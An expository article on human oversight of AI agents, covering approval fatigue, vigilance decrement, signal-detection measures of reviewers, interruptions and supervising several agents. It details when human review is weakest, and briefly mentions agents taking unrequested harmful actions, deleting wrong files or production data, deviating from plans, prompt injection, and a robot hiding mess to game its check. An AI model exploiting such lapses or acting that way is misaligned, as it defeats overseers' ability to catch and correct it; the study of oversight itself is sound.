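# Human oversight of AI agents when the reviewer is distracted or emotionally involved

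## What a reviewer of an AI agent does, and how good review is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own, using tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, such as running commands, editing files, calling outside services and sending messages. Human oversight of AI agents means that people approve, check, correct and stop this work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, software engineering made up nearly half of agents' tool calls through its public interface. Much of the evidence on oversight comes from people who supervise coding agents.

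The reviewer is the person who supervises the agent, often the same person who set the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such a user has to get their own work done through the agent while also granting it permissions, judging whether its steps are accurate and safe, and anticipating their possible consequences.

### Where a person can step in

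The reviewer relies on the record of the agent's steps, which can include the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picked and the exact inputs it gave them, its exchanges with other software, and its output. The record is long and grows quickly, so how much of it a person sees depends on when they look.

A reviewer can first intervene by reading the agent's plan and sending it back before the agent acts, which takes little effort. But the agent may not follow its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

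Reviewers also judge single actions. The agent pauses before acting and waits for a person to allow or refuse the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way by default. Each request is narrow and concrete, but a big job produces a great many of them, so people control a smaller share of the steps. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

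A reviewer can also let the agent run, watch it work, and interrupt when needed. People tend to do this more as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic interprets this as a change of method rather than a loss of oversight, which may well be right, but the reasons for interrupting are less reassuring than the rate. The most common was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These figures don't measure how many harmful actions users caught, or how many they watched without stopping.

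A reviewer can also test the finished result and accept or reject it. This works as a safeguard only if someone can still undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions looked irreversible, but Claude did the classifying, and because agents take a very large number of actions, even 0.8% is a lot.

Finally, people rate outputs so that developers can train models on the ratings. A careless rating has wider effects than a careless approval of one command, because praising a bad output helps teach the model to produce more like it.

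### Scalable oversight

Review takes time, and agents produce work faster than people can read it. Dario Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example is a robot that cleans an office. The owner cares about how happy they would be with the job after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training run, so the training has to use something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns from that signal may learn to hide the mess under the rug. The paper mainly suggests using careful evaluations sparingly and having the system learn from them which quick signals it can trust and when. It describes the same problem with asking a human before each risky action, because there may be too many actions or they may come too fast.

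By 2022 the main concern had shifted from the supervisor's limited time to the supervisor's limited ability. Bowman and colleagues, whose definition appears beside the older one in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills the task requires. Scalable oversight now means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for them to check unaided, for instance by having AI systems criticise each other's work in front of a human judge. The field has made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a method in production.

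In its office-cleaning example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats a person's careful evaluation as the true objective and quicker checks as approximations to it. That is reasonable if the person spends hours on the evaluation and is impartial. If they are half-listening to a meeting, or badly want the robot to have done well, their evaluation is an approximation too, and choosing carefully when to use it won't help.

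### Four conditions of reliable review

Adding a human reviewer to an AI system does not guarantee better results. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that humans and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The question is therefore what a reviewer needs in order to be useful.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a philosophical account of effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead describe the steps from information to intervention.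 Signs of trouble must be available, the reviewer must notice them and interpret them correctly, and the reviewer must then be capable of an intervention that is still feasible.

The two lists overlap heavily, and for sorting failures they reduce to four conditions: the reviewer has the evidence and the skill to judge it, looks at it, weighs it fairly, and can still intervene.

Distraction mainly affects looking, while emotional involvement mainly affects weighing. The wording here differs from that of Sterz and colleagues because good intentions are not quite enough for fair weighing. Someone who has grown fond of an agent, or who has come to work straight from a quarrel, may sincerely want to do the job well and still misjudge the evidence. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by including prior beliefs, biases of judgement and the perceived downsides of intervening among the things that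 shape interpretation.

In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison singled out two safety problems on his weblog, one of which was agents deleting the wrong files or clearing a production database. A hypothetical case of this kind can test whether the distinction is useful. A database administrator with fifteen years' experience has an agent clearing out old test data, and it requests permission to delete a table. The command on her screen names the production database, which holds the live customer data, and she clicks "approve".

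She had the evidence and far more skill than the command required, and she could have stopped it, since nothing would run without her click. That leaves two possible explanations. She may not have read the name of the database, because this was the fortieth request of the afternoon and she was on the phone. Or she may have read it and decided that the agent must mean the test copy, because the agent had been right all day and she had promised a demonstration at four.

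The log entry is the same in both stories, but they call for different remedies. More database training would not help in either. Printing the name in large red letters might prevent the mistake in the first story, but probably not in the second, because she saw the name clearly. A colleague with no stake in the demonstration might help in the second story, but not in the first if he was also on the phone.

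A failure of weighing can turn into a failure to look, because a person who wants the answer to be yes tends to stop reading once they have found a reason for yes. One cause can also weaken several of the four conditions. In Sterz and colleagues' table of what weakens oversight, exhaustion affects knowledge, self-control and intentions, time pressure affects knowledge and the power to act, and a conflict of roles affects only intentions. Knowing which condition failed shows where a review broke down, but not why.

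There is some experimental evidence that people with the skill to find a defect do not always look for one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. On two of the six, the agent delivered a silent defect, meaning code that was wrong but passed the checks supplied with the task. The instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

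More skilled participants fixed more of the defects, but even advanced programmers fixed only 57%, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for self-described beginners. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Some participants ran generic checks that could never have exposed the defect, while others saw evidence of it and misread it. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but the longer time includes fixing the defect as well as looking for it. It is perhaps more informative that the keyboard was idle for 62% of the time when they caught the defect and 43% when they missed it. Reviewers can read and think with little clicking or typing, and those who click and type a lot are not necessarily examining anything.

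In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them how sure they were would not have helped much in identifying the misses.

### Counting catches and false alarms

If a reviewer's activity and confidence are not good measures of review, the reviewer's decisions might be. The easiest figure to collect is the approval rate, since any system that asks for approval can log the answers. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 are safe.

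| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped (of 10) | 8 | 1 |
| Safe requests stopped (of 990) | 22 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.9 | 0.6 |

Both refuse 30 requests and approve 970. A lets two dangerous actions through, B lets through nine.

The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable ones that the reviewer wrongly stops. You need both, because anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by refusing everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, combines them. It assumes that every request gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Impressions of safe requests scatter around a low average in a bell curve, impressions of dangerous requests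 scatter around a higher one, and the reviewer refuses whatever feels more dangerous than some cut-off. That cut-off is the response threshold. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. The score is 0.84 − (−2.01) = 2.85 for A and −1.28 − (−1.89) = 0.61 for B. A reviewer who refused at random would score 0.

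The false alarm rates put both thresholds about two standard deviations above the average safe request, so A and B are about equally ready to refuse an ordinary request. But A is much better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones. Telling B to be stricter would therefore lead B to refuse many safe requests. To stop eight of the ten dangerous requests at the same sensitivity, B would have to refuse about 586 safe ones. A could go from a catch rate of 80% to 95% by refusing about 113.

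The same split helps identify what has gone wrong with a reviewer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the reviewers are language models, uses it to separate two effects that an impressively thorough record of steps could have. Errors might become harder to tell from sound work, which lowers sensitivity, or the reviewer might grow more suspicious of everything, which lowers the threshold. For human reviewers, the obvious guess is that inattention lowers sensitivity, while wanting the agent to succeed raises the threshold, so that the reviewer demands more evidence before saying no. This is only a guess, since wishful reading could also make good and bad requests harder to tell apart.

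Accuracy can't replace these measures, because when dangerous requests are rare, a reviewer can score high by approving everything. A decides correctly in 97.6% of cases and B in 96.2%, but a person who approves all 1,000 requests without reading them gets 99% right.

Sensitivity can mislead when dangerous requests are few. Catching eight out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The formula also breaks down if a reviewer catches all of them or none, because z of 0 or 1 is infinite. A common repair is to add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this repair to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. With 10 dangerous requests and 990 safe ones, it gives the person who approved everything a d′ of 1.6, well above B's.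 The raw counts should always appear next to the score.

A and B both approve 97% of requests, and so would someone who refused every thirty-third request without reading any of them. The approval rate alone is therefore no evidence about the quality of review. To tell these people apart, someone has to know which ten requests were dangerous, and a log of approvals doesn't contain that.

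## Why attention falls during long runs of routine approvals

Claude Code users approve almost everything the agent asks permission to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted either figure, so the difference isn't evidence of a trend. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them, and Anthropic interprets the contrast to mean that people read plans but approve many permission requests by reflex. That may be right, but plans also need changing far more often than routine commands do, and a user who rejects a plan is often just explaining what they wanted.

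Approval fatigue is the usual name for the habit of approving requests without examining them after many routine ones. The term describes the behavior without explaining it. Measuring it requires inserting a bad request among routine ones and seeing who stops it, which Anthropic has now done.

### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

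Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The company's classifier, an AI model that judges actions in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both. Citing this and other tests, the company made the classifier the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

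Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This steep fall explains very little of the failure, because testers were already missing about 83% at the start. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, preventing only 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Even after 50 or more requests, when testers let through about 95 of every 100 dangerous commands, the decline accounts for only 12 of those 95.

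These figures may not apply directly to real work, partly because people guarding a stranger's test environment may reasonably assume that nothing in it matters. Anthropic has some evidence from real use, based on a language model's grading of sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in which the classifier decided. This is consistent with the earlier figures, but people who keep manual approval on may also be doing riskier work.

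It is also unclear how much the testers knew. The company calls them professional testers, but *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart whose caption calls them paid developers. This matters because someone who can't read a shell command will miss a dangerous one however hard they concentrate.

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the vendor swapped in the dangerous command after a set time, the "50 or more" group would be mostly the fastest clickers, who would have got through the most requests by then. One trial per tester also can't show whether about one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven.

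The company also has an interest in the result, because an agent that interrupts less is easier to sell. Willison readily accepted the finding about people, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the claim that the new mode defeats prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

The most awkward omission is the false alarm rate. Anthropic reports how often testers refused the dangerous command but not how often they refused ordinary ones, so nobody can tell whether they got worse at recognising danger or just less willing to refuse anything. Suppose that early in a session they refused 3% of safe commands, which is the refusal rate among Claude Code users in general. With a catch rate of 17%, their sensitivity would be

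d′ = −0.95 − (−1.88) = 0.93

If reviewers still refused 3% of safe commands after 50 requests, a catch rate of 5% would put d′ at 0.24, a severe loss of sensitivity. But if they now refused only 0.5% of safe commands, d′ would still be 0.93, and only their response threshold would have moved. Anthropic did measure false alarms for the classifier. In its tests, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions sampled from Anthropic staff, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

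### Four mechanisms behind approval fatigue

At least four separate mechanisms could produce a reviewer who approves a dangerous command after many safe ones.

The effect studied longest in the laboratory is the vigilance decrement, in which people miss more rare signals the longer they watch for them. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines as their watch went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step, which occurred twelve times every half hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, puts the fall in accuracy at about 10% after the first 30 minutes, with a slower decline after that. Across many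 later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

Unlike a double step, which is over in a moment, a permission request stays on the screen until somebody answers it. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, reviewing the field in the 1970s, concluded that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view. If he was right, the vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for approving a bad request. It is a much better explanation for missing a problem in a log that scrolls past while the agent runs.

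Psychologists have also disagreed since 1963 about what changes in people as they keep watch. That year, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became less willing to report a signal but no worse at telling signals from noise, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that this ability, called sensitivity, fell. According to Klein and Feltmate, the evidence then shifted between these two views. By the late 1970s, studies consistently found that watchers set a stricter threshold for reporting a signal. Where sensitivity also fell significantly, it fell by around 20%. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in a wide range of tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent study that found a stricter threshold, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention, but later studies with the same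 method confirmed only the stricter threshold and the lapses.

Lapses make the argument hard to settle because they can look like both of the other changes. Reviewer A stopped 8 of 10 dangerous requests and wrongly stopped 22 of 990 safe ones, for a d′ of 2.9. If A starts approving every second request unread, A will stop about 4 dangerous requests and 11 safe ones. The false alarm rate halves and d′ drops to 2.0, so A appears both more reluctant to refuse and worse at recognising danger, even though A still judges the requests they read as well as before.

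Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that repeats unchanged. It depends on the number of repetitions and can set in within minutes. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) had people repeatedly dismiss the same pop-up dialog, then changed the text inside it. Heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. That is close to the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, in a test with nearly the same design.

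*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) tracked people's brain activity and eye movements over a working week. Attention to warnings fell with repetition, partly recovered overnight, and fell much less when the warnings kept changing in appearance. Most research on permission prompts comes from outside software development (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), so applying it to coding agents is still largely an inference.

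People also miss things because those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom found anything stopped looking sooner.

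Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key out of habit. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses on rare targets disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that many remained when the search was harder. A person who has pressed "no" forty times may press it again before they finish looking, and a reviewer could easily do the same with "approve".

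Expectations about how rare signals are also outlast the session that created them. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of the signal rate in those tests. A reviewer who has approved thousands of harmless commands over the past year therefore starts the day already expecting harmful ones to be rare.

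A browser game suggests how much expecting threats could matter when people review an agent's commands. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Over more than 409,000 decisions, they missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands. The comparison is loose because the players had chosen a security game and knew that threats were coming. They were also much more willing to refuse commands, blocking the harmless deletion of a build folder 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Still, people who expect danger seem able to spot this sort of command, so lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain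 the testers' misses.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. In the standard experiment, described in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They had to notice when the system sometimes failed to deal with a fault. They caught 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept switching between high and low. In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the failures well even when reliability was constant. So this kind of complacency requires other work that competes for attention, which a person using a coding agent generally has.

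The four mechanisms overlap in practice, but each responds to a different change in the stream of requests.

| Mechanism | What it depends on | A test that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time on watch | Keep the number of requests the same and lengthen the watch: misses rise |
| Habituation | Number of similar requests | Change only the look of the request: misses fall at once |
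| Rare-target misses | How seldom bad requests come | Make bad requests common: catches rise, and so do false alarms |
| Automation complacency | The agent's record and the reviewer's other work | Keep bad requests equally rare but take away the other work: misses fall |

In Anthropic's study, time and the number of requests rose together, so the drop from 17% to 5% fits a vigilance decrement and habituation about equally well. It also fits complacency, since by then Claude had made fifty harmless requests in a row. A vigilance decrement is an unlikely cause of the early misses, because testers near the start of a session hadn't been on watch for long. Those misses could instead come from expectations and habits that testers brought with them, or from having nothing at stake.

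Some approvals that look careless result from missing information in the request, not from inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds 31 in which the user had too little information to judge a command because the prompt didn't show what it would do to their files. Someone who approves a routine-looking setup script also approves whatever the script contains. The most-missed command in the scalex.dev game, "npm run analyze", presented a similar problem, and players approved it 64.7% of the time. The request didn't show that the script would send data to an outside server, although the agent's log just above it did.

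### Depletion, boredom and economy of effort

One explanation for why reviewers put less effort into checking as a run goes on is that monitoring uses up a limited mental resource. Another is that monitoring is dull, so their minds wander. Checking less could also be a reasonable choice, because checking takes effort and rarely finds a problem.

The case for depletion rests on the finding that people perform worse on demanding watches. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection declines more when events come faster, even if the share of signals stays the same. Practice that makes detection automatic, and so nearly effortless, can prevent the decline. But Mackworth found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch could restore performance, as could telling people how they were doing. A phone call provides little rest, so it's hard to see how it could have replenished a depleted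 resource.

Boredom is a better explanation for the phone call finding. It also fits experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours and their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed many signals throughout. But in another researcher's experiment with three displays, the decline began with the first signal. Later work found that extra mental demand improves performance only up to a fairly low level, then makes it worse.

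If watchers are saving effort, how closely they look should depend on how often they find a signal. The rising threshold fits this explanation, since people who learn that signals are rare have good reason to want more evidence before reporting one. The main evidence against it is that urging Mackworth's watchers to be especially attentive had no effect, and the radar operators had every reason to try hard. But urging people to look harder doesn't change how often there is a signal to find, whereas with feedback they know someone is keeping count. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a recent argument that motivation and effort account for much of the decline through their effect on the threshold.

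Decision fatigue is the idea that making choices wears down the capacity to make more of them. Two famous findings did much to popularize it, but neither has held up well. Discussions of approval fatigue nonetheless tend to assume this kind of depletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, for example, uses decision fatigue to explain why users switch off all prompts.

One proposed explanation is ego depletion, the theory that all acts of self-control draw on one common supply. In a 1998 experiment by Baumeister and colleagues, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of the chocolates in front of them gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while people who had been free to eat the chocolates kept going for about 19. A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues found a substantial average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Two large replications later found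 effects close to zero. The first, in which 23 laboratories ran a common protocol with 2,141 people, found an effect of 0.04 (Hagger and colleagues, 2016), and the second, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, found 0.06 (Vohs and colleagues, 2021). A further replication in 12 laboratories by Dang and colleagues (2021) did find an effect, of around 0.1.

*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 parole rulings by Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern survived when they controlled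 for this. Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that at least part of the drop could be an artefact. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will make fewer of them at that point.

Even if hunger alone explains why the judges drifted towards refusing parole, the finding is hard to apply to AI agents, where the worry is that reviewers drift towards approving. Connecting the two requires assuming that tired people take whichever option is easiest, which the parole data alone can't establish.

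Many experiments have confirmed that people get worse at detecting signals during long watches. There's little support for the broader claim that willpower is a general supply that a few minutes' effort can noticeably drain. But the failed replications of that effect used short laboratory tasks, so they don't show that a full day of approvals leaves a reviewer unaffected.

Saving effort is an underrated reason for inattention, because skipping a careful read can be a reasonable choice. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, that reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, and that a reviewer who reads properly catches 80% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer must then read 12,500 requests for each catch, which takes about 69 hours. That is a waste of time if the worst outcome is a lost afternoon, but worthwhile if it is the loss of the customer database. If one request in 100 were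 dangerous, each catch would take about 42 minutes.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users have decided in advance to stop reviewing, and rest won't change that decision. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatically approved actions. Users had chosen automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

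Paying less attention to routine approvals may still be a mistake. Reviewers rarely find out what they missed, so they have little basis for judging how much checking is worthwhile, and the harm may fall on customers or colleagues who had no say in the decision. Reviewers may not even be choosing to pay less attention. In preliminary work with 12 people on their everyday use of AI, Dissanayake and colleagues found that lapses in oversight often happened without the user noticing.

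Justified trust is also hard to distinguish from neglect in field data. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. The reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The median time between an agent submitting a change and its review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably time in the queue.

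Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, mainly because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. I don't think that settles it

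## Interruptions, time pressure and supervising several agents at once

Distraction happens when another task takes a reviewer's attention. A phone call can disrupt even a rested, motivated reviewer's first review of the morning, whereas the vigilance decrement develops over a long watch and habituation develops through repetition. People who use agents are especially prone to distraction because a main reason to use an agent is to do something else while it works. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else, and coming back only to look at what it had built. Another person they interviewed scrolled through YouTube.

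### What happens during an interruption

Suppose the database administrator who approved deleting the production table is now checking a twelve-step cleanup script. She compares each step with a list of the tables that hold customer data. She has just finished step five when a second agent asks her to approve a different action.

The reviewer's first difficulty in resuming her own task comes from having left it abruptly. If she has a moment to think "step six next" before she turns away, she'll find it easier to come back. In *Preparing to Resume an Interrupted Task* (2003), Trafton, Altmann and colleagues gave some people eight seconds' warning of an interruption and others none, and those who got the warning resumed faster. A permission request that takes over the screen gives her no time to prepare.

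While the administrator deals with the second agent, she starts to forget her place in the script. *Memory for Goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) explains why. Each goal in memory has a level of activation, which decays when the person stops using the goal. To resume a task, the person needs its goal to be more active than competing ones, and cues in the surroundings can help. The theory predicts that long interruptions are more disruptive because they leave more time for decay, and demanding ones because they leave less chance to rehearse the old goal. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) tested both predictions on people programming a simulated video recorder, using interruptions of up to about a minute, and both held. The administrator's interruption is about as disruptive as the theory allows, because judging another agent's request is demanding and closely resembles the work she left.

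The resumption cost is the time she then takes to pick up where she left off, plus the errors she makes while doing so. Altmann and Trafton (2007) measured the time part over more than 13,000 interruptions. People responded slowly at first and sped up over about ten responses, or 15 seconds. Altmann and Trafton propose that people recover the context piece by piece, with each piece helping to bring back the next. A reviewer has more to recover than a laboratory participant, including what the agent was supposed to do, what it has already changed and what looked odd before the interruption. A minute seems a reasonable guess for how long that takes.

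She may also resume in the wrong place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), people repeated a sequence of steps while keeping track of their position in their heads. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which they resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled it. They made no more mistakes than usual within the steps themselves, so they had lost their place rather than become generally careless. If the administrator is interrupted after step five and resumes at step eight, steps six and seven go unchecked, and the review will feel normal to her because she believes she has done them.

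A live agent is in one respect harder to return to than these laboratory tasks, which stayed where people had left them. An agent that runs without asking may have taken thirty more steps during the interruption, so even a reviewer who remembers exactly where they left off has to catch up. But the record of those steps stays on the screen, and in Altmann and Trafton's theory, cues like this play a large role in helping people resume a task.

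Interruptions don't always make work worse. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people interrupted while answering emails finished them sooner, with no loss of quality, but felt more stress and time pressure. The telephone call in Mackworth's clock test even improved performance. The effect probably depends on how much the person has to hold in mind. Someone halfway through a twelve-step script can lose track of much more than someone watching a dial or writing a short email. Working faster to make up for lost time is also much more worrying when the work is looking for mistakes.

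Switching tasks can also hurt performance on the next task because people keep thinking about the previous one. Sophie Leroy (2009) called this attention residue in *Why Is It So Hard to Do My Work?*. She had people work on word puzzles and then switch to a kind of review, reading résumés and judging job candidates. People who had to leave the puzzles unfinished found it hard to stop thinking about them and did worse on the résumés. Finishing the puzzles wasn't enough to prevent this. People found it easiest to stop thinking about the puzzles when they had finished them under time pressure. A reviewer who switches between running agents seldom gets this benefit, because each agent's job is still unfinished when the reviewer leaves it.

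### The fan-out formula

People who supervised robots ran into this problem well before people who supervise coding agents did. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave a formula for fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run at once. Applied to agents, it reads:

number of agents = unattended time / attention time + 1

If an agent can work unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of review, one reviewer can supervise six agents, because there is time to review five others while the first one works (20/4 + 1 = 6). If the reviewer also needs a minute to regain context at every visit, each review takes 5 minutes and the number of agents falls to five (20/5 + 1 = 5).

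The unattended time is the difficult number to supply. Olsen and Goodrich meant the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The time an agent runs before it stops is easy to measure, but it is a different quantity. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the median run of Claude Code up to January 2026 lasted about 45 seconds and the longest lasted over 45 minutes. An agent that runs for 45 minutes may delete the wrong folder in the second minute, so nobody can safely ignore it for the whole run.

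The short runs leave little time for a second agent anyway. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to read the result of a 45-second run, the formula gives 2.5 agents, or 2 with 15 seconds of recovery. For a 45-minute run with 5 minutes of attention, it gives 10, but that assumes the reviewer can check 45 minutes of work as quickly as 20. If the review takes a fifth of the running time, as in the first example, a 45-minute run needs 9 minutes of review and the formula gives 6 again, before adding any recovery time. Longer runs therefore spread the time spent regaining context over more work, but beyond that, they let one person supervise more agents only if that person reads a smaller share of what the agents do.

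Fan-out also goes up when reviews get worse. A reviewer who skims for 2 minutes when the work needs 4, and spends another minute regaining context, can run 20/3 + 1, or nearly 8 agents. The formula doesn't include the catch rate, so a manager who looked only at the number of agents per person would mistake this increase for progress.

### Queues and urgent errors

Even with honest figures, five agents is a ceiling. Five visits of 5 minutes fill the whole 25-minute cycle, so the reviewer never has a free moment, and the plan works only if the agents finish neatly in turn. Real agents finish when they finish. Suppose instead that running and review times vary randomly around averages of 20 and 5 minutes (with an exponential distribution, the usual textbook choice) and that one reviewer takes the requests in order. Queueing theory then gives these results:

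| Agents | Requests that arrive during another review | Average wait before review begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.0 minutes |
| 3 | 38% | 2.3 minutes |
| 4 | 55% | 4.0 minutes |
| 5 | 69% | 6.2 minutes |
| 6 | 80% | 9.0 minutes |

An agent that has stopped to ask permission can't do damage while it waits, but the queue can make the reviews worse. With five agents, more than two-thirds of requests arrive while the reviewer is busy with another one, and each may interrupt that work. The time needed to resume an interrupted review, which the formula fixes at one minute, is therefore likely to rise with the number of agents. Seeing the queue also gives the reviewer a reason to hurry.

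An agent that doesn't stop to ask can go wrong while the reviewer is checking another one. Suppose a reviewer visits five agents in strict rotation, leaving each alone for 20 minutes at a time. If an agent goes wrong at a random point in that gap and must be stopped within 2 minutes, the reviewer will arrive in time in one case out of ten. An alarm would improve the odds, provided that it goes off and the reviewer drops everything else. It would help less if several agents went wrong at once, which is quite likely when they run on the same model or follow the same mistaken instruction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the failures of concern.

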